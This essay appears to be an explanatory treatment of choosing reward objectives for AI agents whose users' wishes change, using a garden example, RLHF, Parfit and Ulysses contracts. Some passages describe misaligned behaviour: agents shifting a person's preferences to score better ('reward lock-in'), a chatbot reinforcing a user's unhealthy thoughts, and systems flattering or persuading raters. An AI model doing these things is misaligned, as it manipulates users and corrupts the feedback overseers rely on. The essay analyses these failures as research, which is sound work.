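# Which reward function an AI agent should optimize when a person's wishes change over time

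## A model of changing wishes, and an example to test objectives on

An AI agent is a program that acts in a series of steps, where each action changes the situation it faces next. To measure how well an agent serves a person, designers usually use a reward function, a rule that scores each step by how well it fits the person's wishes at some moment. The agent's job is to find the behavior with the highest total score. Most of the theory uses one fixed reward function. But people's wishes change, so an agent that works for someone over months or years will eventually have several reward functions to choose from, all belonging to the same person.

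*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes at least two ways that designers give an AI an unchanging target. Some choose a set of values or desired behaviors once and train toward it. Makers of personalized assistants infer what a user currently prefers and aim at that. Personalization also aims at a snapshot, though it looks more responsive, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot can misrepresent what the person is committed to over a longer period.

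*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a small example. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it defeats the purpose of her original request, which she made for this kind of situation. If it refuses, it overrides an adult who has changed her mind. More information about Alice would not obviously help, because her earlier and current wishes are both already clear, and the assistant lacks a rule for which of them counts.

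Designers often supply that rule without saying so. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements during a conversation, and a grader then checks the agent's work against the requirements that stand at the end. Eight recent language models earned full marks on 58 to 64 percent of the tasks when they received the final version directly, but on only 18 to 26 percent when they had to recover it from the most heavily revised conversations. So agents are bad at keeping up with a user who revises. But the benchmark also assumes that the last version is the one to satisfy. That is clearly right for someone revising a database query, since the earlier versions were drafts. Alice's first request was not a draft, and an assistant graded by her final intent would have to order the fast food.

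### The standard model, with one reward function

The standard model of an agent that acts in steps is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. A state describes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. A transition function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state will be $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ scores the step from $s$ to $s'$.

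An episode is the stretch of steps over which the agent acts and is scored, numbered from 0 to $H-1$, where $H$ is the horizon. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says what the agent does in every situation it can meet, including the ones that never come up. The best policy is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

the sum of the rewards over the episode, averaged over whatever chance enters into it.

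Because the agent maximizes a sum of rewards, it can plan, accepting a poor step now for good ones later. Changing wishes cause most of the trouble in these plans, because a sacrifice that the person's current wishes fully justify may bring its benefit only when the person wants something else.

### Making the reward function a variable

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues introduce the dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It consists of

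$$\langle S, \Theta, A, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle.$$

States and actions are as before, but the model adds $\Theta$, a set of reward parameters. Each $\theta \in \Theta$ represents a state of mind the person can be in and has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ now gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the person's next state of mind.

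Every $R_\theta$ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in some other state of mind. On an evening when Alice asks for fast food, her original reward function gives a high number to "refuse the order", while the reward function she holds that evening gives it a low number. A model that recorded only how people feel about things as they happen would leave out the first number, and with it Alice's original request.

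Carroll and colleagues count any change inside the person that affects how they evaluate a step as a change of $\theta$, so changes in beliefs and moods count as well as changes in preferences. Their working definition of $R_\theta$ is the reward function that the best available reward-learning technique would produce if applied to the person in that state of mind. Such techniques also pick up the effects of hunger and bad temper. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to say that a person's reward function has changed because they have just eaten breakfast and don't want another, and a modeler can usually include such factors in the state $s$ instead. But they let the modeler decide which factors to treat this way, and doubt that anyone can separate all of them cleanly from preferences.

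The model also has an acknowledged gap, which is that an $R_\theta$ scores what happens in the world but not the change of mind itself. Alice can express "refuse me later", but she has no direct way to express "I would hate to become someone who no longer cares about this".

### Change that the agent does not cause

As it stands, the joint transition function lets the next $\theta$ depend on the agent's action, so the agent could set about changing what the person wants. Exogenous change rules this out: the person's reward function changes in the same way whatever the agent does. Formally, the transition function splits into two factors,

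$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t) = \mathcal{T}_S(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)\;\mathcal{T}_\Theta(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t).$$

The state of the world may depend on the action, its own past and the person's state of mind, but the person's state of mind depends only on its own previous value.

This split comes from work on quite different problems. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) stated it, and Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) use it in the same form in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* for things like share prices and rainfall. The operator of a reservoir changes the water level by releasing water, but does not affect the rain. Under exogenous change, the agent likewise does not affect the person's wishes.

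The second factor leaves out $s_t$ as well as $a_t$ because the agent could otherwise influence $\theta$ through the state. For example, if Alice's taste for fast food depended on what was in her kitchen, an assistant that does the shopping could change her taste by choosing what to buy, even though no action affected $\theta$ directly. Carroll and colleagues call the reward parameters "uninfluenceable" when every policy leads to the same probabilities for the whole sequence of $\theta$s as doing nothing would. The split guarantees this but is a little stricter than it needs to be. Wishes could also depend on the season, which the agent can't affect, and a modeler would then count the season as part of the exogenous half.

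Exogenous change makes the problem easier in two ways. First, an agent that can influence wishes may score well by making the person easier to please, and it is then hard to tell whether a bad outcome comes from that influence or from the wrong reward function. If wishes change exogenously, only the choice of reward function can be at fault. Second, an agent normally has to try actions to find out what they do, but Maran and colleagues point out that it can learn an exogenous process by watching it. Their algorithm for this setting omits the usual exploration bonus. An assistant that can see its user's state of mind could likewise learn how that user's wishes tend to change by observation alone.

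Treating changes in a person's wishes as exogenous, or unaffected by the assistant, makes the model less realistic. Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems people use will affect their users' preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. The assumption seems most defensible when the cause of the change is large and the assistant has little part in it, such as when someone grows older, falls ill or has a child.

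### When the reward functions disagree

A change of wishes need not create any problem. If a gardener comes to care twice as much about everything in the garden, all the rewards double and the policies that were best before are still best. Carroll and colleagues call a policy optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximizes the same expected sum as in an ordinary MDP, with $R_\theta$ in place of $R$ at every step, whatever state of mind the person is in by then. They call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable $\theta$, where "reachable" means that the person has some chance of being in that state of mind at some step under some policy. In an unambiguous DR-MDP, the obvious choice is a policy that is optimal with respect to every reachable $\theta$. In an ambiguous one, the designer has to decide which version of the person should count.

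Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula can reliably make that decision from the numbers alone, because two situations can have the same mathematical structure and still call for opposite answers. Their two examples involve an agent that influences the person, but the same problem arises when the agent doesn't cause the change. Suppose that, halfway through an episode, one person recovers from severe depression and another sinks into it. Suppose also that both cases have the same states, actions and rewards, so the numbers for the earlier wishes match across the cases, as do those for the later wishes. Most people would want an assistant to lean toward the later wishes in the first case and the earlier wishes in the second, but a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the cases alike.

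One could reply that the description is incomplete and should have included the depression. That seems right, but in practice a designer would have to anticipate everything of this kind that could matter and include it in the model, and the authors doubt that anyone can.

### Why it doesn't help to put θ into the state

People who know MDPs tend to object that none of this machinery is necessary. They argue that a state is supposed to contain everything relevant, so it should include the person's state of mind, giving $\dot{s}_t = (s_t, \theta_t)$. A single, unchanging reward function $R(\dot{s}_t, a_t, \dot{s}_{t+1})$ can then take the state of mind into account.

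The designer still has to choose the reward values. In the state "Alice wants a burger, having earlier asked for refusals", present Alice would give delivering a burger a high reward and original Alice would give it a low one, but the reward function allows only one value. To choose it, the designer has to decide how to weigh the two evaluations, which is the question the enlarged state was supposed to remove.

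The most natural entry to use is the one given by $\theta_t$, the state of mind at that step. Carroll and colleagues observe that a designer who does this has chosen one particular objective, scoring each step by the wishes of the moment, without arguing for it over the alternatives. The step also leads to $\theta_{t+1}$, which may score it differently, so this isn't the only reading. Ordinary definitions of an MDP make the choice easy to miss. Maran and colleagues, for instance, like many authors, allow a separate reward function for every step of the episode. The mathematics doesn't require a designer to fill those slots with the person's reward functions in the order the person holds them, though it is tempting to do so.

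A claim close to the objection is true. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any function $U(\xi)$ that scores whole episodes, where $\xi$ is the full record of states, states of mind and actions, some ordinary MDP has exactly the same optimal policies. In this MDP, the state contains the entire history so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it is $U(\xi)$. So a problem with changing wishes always reduces to a problem with one unchanging reward function once the designer has chosen $U$, but the theorem doesn't help the designer choose it.

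### The garden example

Scoring the same small example under each objective makes their differences easier to see. An assistant looks after a person's garden for an episode of four steps, numbered 0 to 3. The person wants vegetables at steps 0 and 1 and flowers at steps 2 and 3. This change happens whatever the assistant does, and the assistant knows about it from the start unless a variant of the example changes this. There are two reward functions, the vegetable reward and the flower reward, and four actions.

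| Action | What it yields | By the vegetable reward | By the flower reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow vegetables | Vegetables at that step | 1 | 0 |
| Grow flowers | Flowers at that step | 0 | 1 |
| Work on the greenhouse | Nothing at steps 0, 1 and 2, then vegetables at step 3 if the assistant worked on it at all three | 6, at step 3 | 0 |
| Plant permanent vegetable beds | Nothing at that step, then vegetables at every later step | 1 at each later step | 0 |

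The greenhouse never yields anything unless the assistant does all three steps of work. The harvest takes up the whole of step 3, so the assistant grows nothing else then. The assistant can plant the permanent beds at any step, but from then on it can take no other action, including growing flowers, working on the greenhouse, or digging the beds up.

The example includes the greenhouse as an investment whose last stage of work falls after the person's wishes have changed. It includes the beds as a commitment, which lets the assistant remove some of its own choices while the person still wants vegetables.

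In the DR-MDP for the garden example, the state records the step number, how much work has gone into the greenhouse, and whether the beds are in place. $\Theta$ has two members, one for each reward function. The change from vegetables to flowers depends on the step number as well as the previous $\theta$, but this isn't a problem because the assistant can't affect the step number. Nothing in the example is random, so a policy is just a list of the assistant's actions at each step, or a plan for short.

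Every plan gets three scores. The vegetable total adds up the vegetable reward over all four steps, and the flower total does the same with the flower reward. The real-time total scores each step by the reward function the person holds at that step, so it uses the vegetable reward at steps 0 and 1 and the flower reward at steps 2 and 3. Here is the plan that grows vegetables twice and then flowers twice:

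| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants | vegetables | vegetables | flowers | flowers | |
| The assistant grows | vegetables | vegetables | flowers | flowers | |
| Vegetable reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Flower reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward held at that step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Its scores, always in the order vegetable total, flower total, real-time total, are (2, 2, 4).

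The real-time total adds points from one reward function to points from another, which makes sense only if a vegetable point and a flower point are the same size. That equality is stipulated in the garden example, but Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists disagree about whether such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves make sense.

The garden is normatively ambiguous because no plan is best by both reward functions. The highest possible flower total is 4, and only a plan that grows flowers at every step reaches it. That plan has a vegetable total of 0, which the plan in the table beats. The plan in the table provides, at every step, exactly what the person then wants, but the reward functions still conflict because the vegetable reward also scores steps 2 and 3, where it assigns flowers a reward of 0. A designer may reasonably think that a wish the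 person has dropped should not be used to score later steps, but in Alice's case the same view implies that the assistant should order the fast food.

The candidates for the assistant's objective are these:

- The initial-reward objective scores every step by the reward function the person held at the start, which in the garden means maximizing the vegetable total.
- The final-reward objective scores every step by the reward function the person holds at the end, which means maximizing the flower total.
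- The real-time objective scores each step by the reward function the person holds at that step, and adds up.
- The current-reward objective has the agent plan the whole remaining future by the reward function the person holds now, and plan again at the next step.
- An aggregate objective combines the scores given by several of the person's reward functions, for instance as a weighted sum.

The other objectives each give a finished episode one score, but under the current-reward objective the agent's reward function changes whenever the person's wishes do, so the agent may undo at step 2 what it began at step 0. Its behavior also depends on how it expects to choose later. A change-ignoring planner plans as if its later choices would serve today's reward function, while a change-foreseeing planner predicts that they will serve a different one and takes that into account.

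Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, some of which they include mainly to keep an agent from influencing people. Exogenous change makes some of the eight redundant. One maximizes real-time reward on condition that the person's wishes develop as they would have without the agent. Under exogenous change every policy meets this condition, so the objective is equivalent to the real-time objective. Another scores each step by the reward functions the person would have held at that step had the agent done nothing, weighted by their probabilities. In the garden, the course of the person's wishes is certain, so this objective is also equivalent to the real-time objective.

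## Scoring everything by the wishes held at the start

The initial-reward objective takes the reward function the person holds at step 0 and scores the whole episode by it. In the notation of the DR-MDP, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\big].$$

This is the ordinary MDP objective written out step by step, with a subscript that stays at $\theta_0$ even when the person's state of mind changes. Later states of mind can still matter indirectly, because what people do depends on what they want. If the gardener might start pulling up vegetables after coming to prefer flowers, an agent with this objective would plan around that as it would any other threat to the vegetables.

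### The greenhouse gets built

In the garden example the person starts out wanting vegetables, so the assistant looks for the plan with the highest vegetable total.

| Plan | Vegetable total | Flower total | Real-time total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the greenhouse three times, then harvest | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Grow vegetables at every step | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Plant the permanent beds at step 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
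| Grow vegetables twice, then flowers twice | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The greenhouse wins, with scores of (6, 0, 0). At steps 0 and 1 the person would like vegetables and gets building work. At step 3 a large harvest of vegetables arrives for someone who now wants flowers. The assistant knew about the change from the start, so a better forecast would not have helped. (It has no use for the permanent beds, since its objective never changes and it doesn't need to tie its own hands.)

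The best possible real-time total is 4, so the person loses 4 points by this measure. Raising the greenhouse payoff doesn't increase that loss by itself. At 60 or 600 points, the assistant builds the same greenhouse and the person still loses 4. But a higher payoff can justify a longer project. Suppose the episode has 100 steps, the greenhouse needs work at the first 99, and the harvest is worth 101 vegetable points. Growing vegetables throughout would earn 100, so the assistant builds. If the person comes to want flowers at any time before the harvest, none of the 100 steps gives them what they want at that step. The loss can be made arbitrarily large by lengthening the project and raising the payoff to match.

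It can also be done in four steps. Suppose the person at step 3 dislikes the glut of vegetables and scores the harvest at $-k$. The real-time total is then $-k$, but the assistant still builds the greenhouse, however large $k$ is, because $k$ appears only in the flower reward.

Carroll and colleagues also claim that this objective can do arbitrarily badly in real time, but in their example the agent changes the person's wishes. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he loses 10 points a step by his new wishes. The garden example shows that the problem can arise without this kind of influence.

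The greenhouse does worse on the real-time measure at every step, so ranking it doesn't require comparing vegetable points with flower points. By the wishes held at each step, growing vegetables twice and then flowers twice gives the person 1 point every time, and the greenhouse gives 0. One could object that the real-time total adds two different kinds of point, but that matters less here than it usually would.

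### Learning a reward model once

The objective resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the AI system to score well by the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these stages and a penalty that keeps the system from drifting too far from its starting point. If people make all the comparisons before the system is trained, the reward model records what they wanted at that time.

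Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward model from the current preferences of a user, Charlie, and then train the chatbot to maximize that reward over long simulated conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later on his own.

RLHF matches the initial-reward objective only loosely, and how well it matches depends on what counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF for language models to the final-reward objective, if each step is a word fragment and the rater judges the response after reading it. RLHF is closest to the initial-reward objective when the system acts over many turns and nobody consults the user again after the reward model is finished.

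Carroll and colleagues call one danger of this design "reward lock-in", where an AI system keeps a person unnaturally attached to one reward function. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could freeze the values of a whole society. Reward lock-in can't happen when change is exogenous, because the agent can't influence what the person wants. But the agent can still lock in its own behavior, as when the assistant keeps building the greenhouse after the gardener has fallen in love with flowers.

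### Why someone would freeze the reward

The objective has practical advantages. With a single reward function, the agent's plan at step 0 remains its best plan at every later step unless something unexpected happens, so it never abandons half-finished work. The designer doesn't have to compare an earlier self's points with a later self's. Sometimes the early wishes are also the right ones to follow, and an assistant with this objective would keep to Alice's original request.

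There is also an argument that freezing is simply what rationality requires. It came up in response to a model of inconsistent preferences by Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*. The model describes a person with two sources of reward, a long-term one $R^l$ and a short-term one $R^s$, which covers things like food and drugs. At turn $t$ the person values the future at

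$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\left(\gamma_l^{\tau} R^l_{t+\tau} + \gamma_s^{\tau} R^s_{t+\tau}\right), \qquad 0 < \gamma_s < \gamma_l \le 1.$$

The two $\gamma$s are discount factors, which shrink a reward more the further away it is, and the short-term reward shrinks faster. At every turn the person recalculates the total from the present. A short-term reward fifty turns away therefore counts for almost nothing, but it counts in full when its turn comes. As a result, the person makes sensible long-term plans, drops them when a temptation comes along, and presumably regrets it.

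Freezing the reward means keeping the sum as it stood at turn 0. After $\tau$ turns, the weight on the short-term reward relative to the long-term one is $(\gamma_s/\gamma_l)^{\tau}$. Armstrong's post inverts this ratio. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the relative weight falls below 1 percent by turn 50. An agent optimizing the frozen sum would soon act as if the person didn't care about pleasure, though the person cares about it at every turn. Armstrong concludes that freezing almost entirely destroys one of the person's two sources of reward.

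Armstrong didn't find the alternatives ideal either. Giving both rewards the same discount factor makes the person consistent, but it also gives short-term pleasures far more weight in long-range plans than they had before. The third option is to look at how the person lives and design a reward function that produces roughly the same mix of discipline and indulgence, with less waste.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied in a comment under the post that freezing seems correct by definition. An agent designing a new agent will judge the designs by its present utility function, and by that standard the best design is usually one that follows the same function.

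Someone who ranks possible assistants by the vegetable reward will put the initial-reward assistant first, because no other assistant gets a higher vegetable total. At step 2, the same reasoning would lead that person to choose an assistant that maximizes the flower reward. So the argument gives a different "correct" answer whenever the wishes change, and it favors the first answer only because the person holds those wishes when the assistant is built. It explains what the present self would choose, but not what a helper owes the later self, who has to live with the result and had no part in the design.

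I think the argument does better if the initial wishes already allow for a change of mind.

If people at step 0 were asked what the assistant should do if they later came to want flowers, many would tell it to grow flowers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a reward function can express this kind of wish if the state $s$ contains enough information to show what the person currently wants. The initial reward function would then give flowers a high score at steps 2 and 3, and the initial-reward objective would produce the (2, 2, 4) plan. But a reward model that learns from comparisons between outputs won't learn such a wish unless someone asks about it, and some people, when asked, would tell the assistant not to grow flowers even if they came to want them.

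### Asking to be held to one's wishes

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me", and says that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

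Parfit thinks she might plausibly feel bound to refuse, out of loyalty to the young man she married. But he treats the case as unusual. Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to them, whatever the promise said. Suppose a general orders an attack at dawn and tells the troops to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who asks a friend to withhold cigarettes, however much he begs, is different because addiction impairs his judgment. The Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife can consider herself bound only if she thinks the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised.

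That is a lot to believe about a change of ideals, and Beck (1989) argues in *Parfit and the Russians* that it undermines the case. If the two selves are so separate that the older one can't release the wife, then the younger one can't sign away the older one's inheritance either, since on Parfit's own account nobody can bind another self by a promise. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed after some twenty years, which weakens her obligation. The husband, meanwhile, keeps many of his memories and traits, which Beck says gives him some standing to release her.

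The objection also applies to the initial-reward objective. One could defend this objective in the gardener's case by saying that the flower lover is a different self with no authority over the assistant, but then it's unclear why the vegetable lover should control that other self's garden. Parfit also mentions a kind of promise that avoids this problem: "I shall help you, and all of your later selves". Someone who takes on an assistant for many years probably expects something closer to this promise, and the initial-reward objective doesn't provide it.

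### Ulysses contracts

Psychiatry uses an arrangement like the Russian's. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a patient consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment during a future crisis. The name comes from Homer's Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that, unlike standard advance directives, these directives cannot be revoked in the circumstances they were written for. They suit conditions such as bipolar disorder. During an episode, people with these conditions sometimes refuse treatment and act against their deeply held values, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

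People sometimes deliberately give their earlier wishes authority over their later ones, and following the earlier wishes then looks like respect for the person. But this authority is limited to treatment in a crisis, and a member of the treatment team signs the directive along with the patient. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies the main concern as confirming that the patient's capacity to decide is impaired when clinicians act on the directive. Some proposals go further. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that such contracts are usually meant to override the patient's resistance even when the patient is most likely legally competent, and it opposes them for that disorder.

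Lawmakers have also been cautious. According to *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*, English law gives an advance directive the same status as a competent adult's present decision if it is clearly established and applies to the circumstances. The Netherlands has had rules for self-binding directives since 2008, but very few patients have completed one. German law had no explicit provisions for them when the German study appeared.

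The initial-reward objective has none of these limits. It applies the person's earlier wishes to everything for the whole episode, whether the person is in a crisis or has just taken up a new hobby. It also doesn't require anyone's consent. A patient who signs a Ulysses contract knows what it is for, but a user who compares two chatbot answers has no reason to think the choice will bind them later. Alice is more like the patient because she explicitly asked for refusals. Her case supports honoring explicit requests of this kind, which is much narrower than freezing all of her wishes.

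### Static and dynamic alignment

"Do what the person wants" can mean the particular things the person wanted during training, or whatever the person wants at any given time. An AI system with the first target has static alignment, and one with the second has dynamic alignment.

One argument for dynamic alignment is that human values tend to improve, so a system fixed to today's values would hold back future generations. This argument is weaker for a single person over a few years, because people's wishes can get worse, as the young Russian feared. The argument from autonomy applies more directly. People are entitled to change their minds, and a static system would keep acting on their old wishes.

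The arguments for static alignment are mostly practical. A fixed target is harder for a malicious outsider to alter, and the system doesn't need to monitor people to find out what they want now. The system also doesn't have to interpret conflicting desires. At 11:30 at night, someone who resolved to exercise every day may want only to sleep, and "what the person wants" could then mean the resolution, the wish for sleep, or what they would say after thinking it over. Dynamic alignment covers all of these objectives, so a designer who prefers it still has to choose one.

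Early wishes may also be more carefully considered than later ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses participants whose moral choices came to depend on fewer features in later sessions. An AI should perhaps follow their earlier choices if they had stopped weighing all the information, but the later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. This is a reason to find out why the choices changed, rather than to favor the earlier ones in general.

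### Relearning the reward model

A designer can repeat the learn-then-train method. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a move toward RLHF that trains the reward model repeatedly instead of once. Designers usually do this because training changes the AI system, which then produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. That reason has little to do with changing wishes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that retraining reduces this mismatch but also keeps changing the objective and creates a feedback loop between the system and its evaluator.

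Relearning also picks up changes in what people want. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a person whose wishes the AI has already locked in may report those same wishes again. This problem doesn't arise when the change is exogenous, because the person would have come to hold the newly reported wishes anyway. If the designer relearns the reward model every $k$ steps, and each relearning is accurate, the agent acts on outdated wishes for at most $k-1$ steps after a change.

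Relearning doesn't recover work the agent has already done, though. If the garden assistant relearns at the start of step 2, it can switch to flowers for the rest of the episode, but its two steps of work on the greenhouse are wasted. Relearning at step 3 changes nothing, because the harvest is already under way. Each new model also still treats the latest wishes as permanent. If the agent relearns at every step, the method becomes the current-reward objective.

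Retraining is expensive, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers the reward function from a few examples of a person's preferences, without retraining. It argues that the person's choices alone don't always identify the right reward function, and that also using the time taken to make each choice can solve this problem. This would make updates cheaper, but the designer would still have to decide what to do with the wishes each update replaces.

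### Choosing a different reference point

The fixed reward function does not have to be the initial one. Carroll and colleagues define a privileged-reward objective, which keeps the formula for the initial-reward objective but replaces $\theta_0$ with a reference state of mind $\theta^*$ of the designer's choosing. This avoids arbitrarily favoring what the person wanted at the start. If depression begins or ends during the episode, for instance, the designer can pick the wishes the person holds when well. But the quality of the objective depends on the choice of $\theta^*$, which requires the designer to judge which version of the person should represent them overall, and the person may well disagree.

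The reference can be a state of mind that the person never reaches. Some methods try to infer what people would want without their cognitive biases. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" goes further and uses what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers can determine such wishes in practice. A learning method would need either an accurate model of human bias, which earlier work showed is impossible to learn in general, or feedback from the person in an ideal state of mind that nobody can occupy.

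Designers can also privilege one reward by accident. Most RLHF pipelines train a single reward model on pooled judgments, which may come from many people at different times. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a fixed mixture works like a $\theta^*$ that possibly nobody has ever held. It balances all those people's wishes arbitrarily, and they think the balance is unlikely to be right unless someone has deliberately worked it out.

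## Scoring everything by the wishes held at the end

The final-reward objective scores the whole episode by the reward function the person ends up with. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

which differs from the initial-reward objective only in the subscript. Carroll and colleagues give the intuition behind it: people refine their wants and judgments over time, so they judge best in retrospect. Many adults are glad of the piano practice they hated as children.

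In the formula, $\theta_H$ is the state of mind just after the last step. The garden example specifies what the person wants only at steps 0 to 3, so the calculations below use the person's reward function at the last step.

### Flowers from the first step

To get the highest flower total, the assistant grows flowers at every step, which scores (0, 4, 2). At steps 0 and 1, it grows no vegetables even though it knows the person wants them. Growing vegetables twice and then flowers twice would have given a real-time total of 4, so the person loses 2 points by that measure.

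The loss can be much larger. Suppose the episode has 100 steps and the person wants vegetables until the last one. The assistant still grows flowers throughout, so the real-time total is 1 out of a possible 100.

Alice's assistant would behave just as oddly. If it foresaw that she would end up wanting fast food, it would order fast food from the first day, while she was still asking for help with her health.

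### Where the episode stops

The objective also depends on when the episode ends. Here is what the assistant does if someone cuts the garden example short:

| Steps in the episode | Wanted at the last step | The assistant grows | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | vegetables | vegetables twice | (2, 0, 2) |
| 3 | flowers | flowers three times | (0, 3, 1) |
| 4 | flowers | flowers four times | (0, 4, 2) |

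Adding a third step reverses the assistant's first two actions, although the person wants the same things at steps 0 and 1 as before. Under the final-reward objective, a longer episode can change which reward function the assistant optimizes. The initial-reward assistant also changes its first action with the length of the episode, but this is ordinary planning, because its reward function stays the same and the greenhouse is worth building only if there are four steps.

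Designers often choose an episode's length for practical reasons unrelated to the person. If a gardener wants vegetables every summer and flowers every winter, an assistant whose year-long episodes end in December would serve the winter wishes all year, and one whose episodes end in June would serve the summer wishes. For an assistant that stays with someone for life, the final wishes are those the person holds on their last day, possibly with severe dementia.

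### Forecasting the last wishes

An initial-reward assistant can ask the person at step 0 what they want. A final-reward assistant needs a forecast, and forecasts can be uncertain. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the person switches to flowers at step 2, and otherwise they want vegetables to the end. The assistant knows $p$, sees at step 2 which way things have gone, and makes the best of the last two steps. Its final score depends on how it spent the first two:

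| Steps 0 and 1 | Score if the person switches | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow flowers | 4 | 2 | $2 + 2p$ |
| Grow vegetables | 2 | 4 | $4 - 2p$ |
| Work on the greenhouse | 2 | 6 | $6 - 4p$ |

Starting on the greenhouse is best when $p$ is below 2/3, and starting on flowers is best when it is above. At $p = 0.6$ the person will probably switch, but the assistant still starts on the greenhouse, because its expected score is 3.6 against 3.2 for flowers. If the person does switch, the assistant abandons the greenhouse and grows flowers twice, which scores (0, 2, 2). It allowed for both outcomes from the start, so this change isn't time-inconsistent. But whatever the value of $p$, the assistant never grows vegetables at steps 0 and 1, when the person wants them.

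Uncertainty also brings back the problem of comparing points. An assistant that is sure of the final wishes uses only one reward function, but an unsure assistant has to average flower points in one possible future with vegetable points in another. If each flower point counted double, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

Carroll and colleagues think this may be one of the two hardest of their eight objectives to optimize. One difficulty is that the agent can't know what an early step is worth until it knows what the person will want at the end.

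### Learning something, or just wanting something else

Suppose the gardener switches to flowers because a soil test at step 2 finds lead, so the vegetables were never safe to eat. The later judgment is then also the better one for steps 0 and 1. The gardener wanted food at step 0 but would have asked for flowers after seeing the test, and an assistant that foresees the switch and grows flowers from the start acts on that better-informed wish.

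Now suppose the gardener simply gets tired of vegetables. Nothing the later gardener knows would change the earlier gardener's mind. Hearing "you'll prefer flowers one day" is no reason to want fewer vegetables this week. The only reason to favor the later wishes in this case is that they come last. If the gardener had preferred flowers first and vegetables later, the final-reward objective would have favored vegetables throughout.

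So the intuition about retrospect supports the objective only when the person has learned something, and even then only indirectly, because the end of the episode is useful here only in that people usually know more by then. Carroll and colleagues mention that changes of belief can also be handled by scoring every step as the person would with correct beliefs. An assistant that did this and knew about the lead would avoid growing vegetables to eat, even if it served the wishes held at the start.

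### Ratings that come after the answer

When Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this objective, they assume that a rater scores each of two responses from the state of mind that response produced, and prefers the one with the higher score. The rater also has to start each response in the same state of mind, as if someone had reset it, and Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of a preference change. A user who rates a whole conversation once, at the end, matches the objective more closely.

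The likeness is weaker when changes in wishes are exogenous, meaning the AI system doesn't cause them, because such changes will rarely happen while a rater reads a few paragraphs. A rater's mind changes during reading mostly because of the response itself, which gives the AI system a reason to flatter or persuade that it wouldn't have if the changes were exogenous.

A rating at the end may not reflect the whole conversation, either. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in production, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up on early clarifying questions and give it to the final, concrete answer. Models trained to predict these clicks favored wordy answers over clarifying questions.

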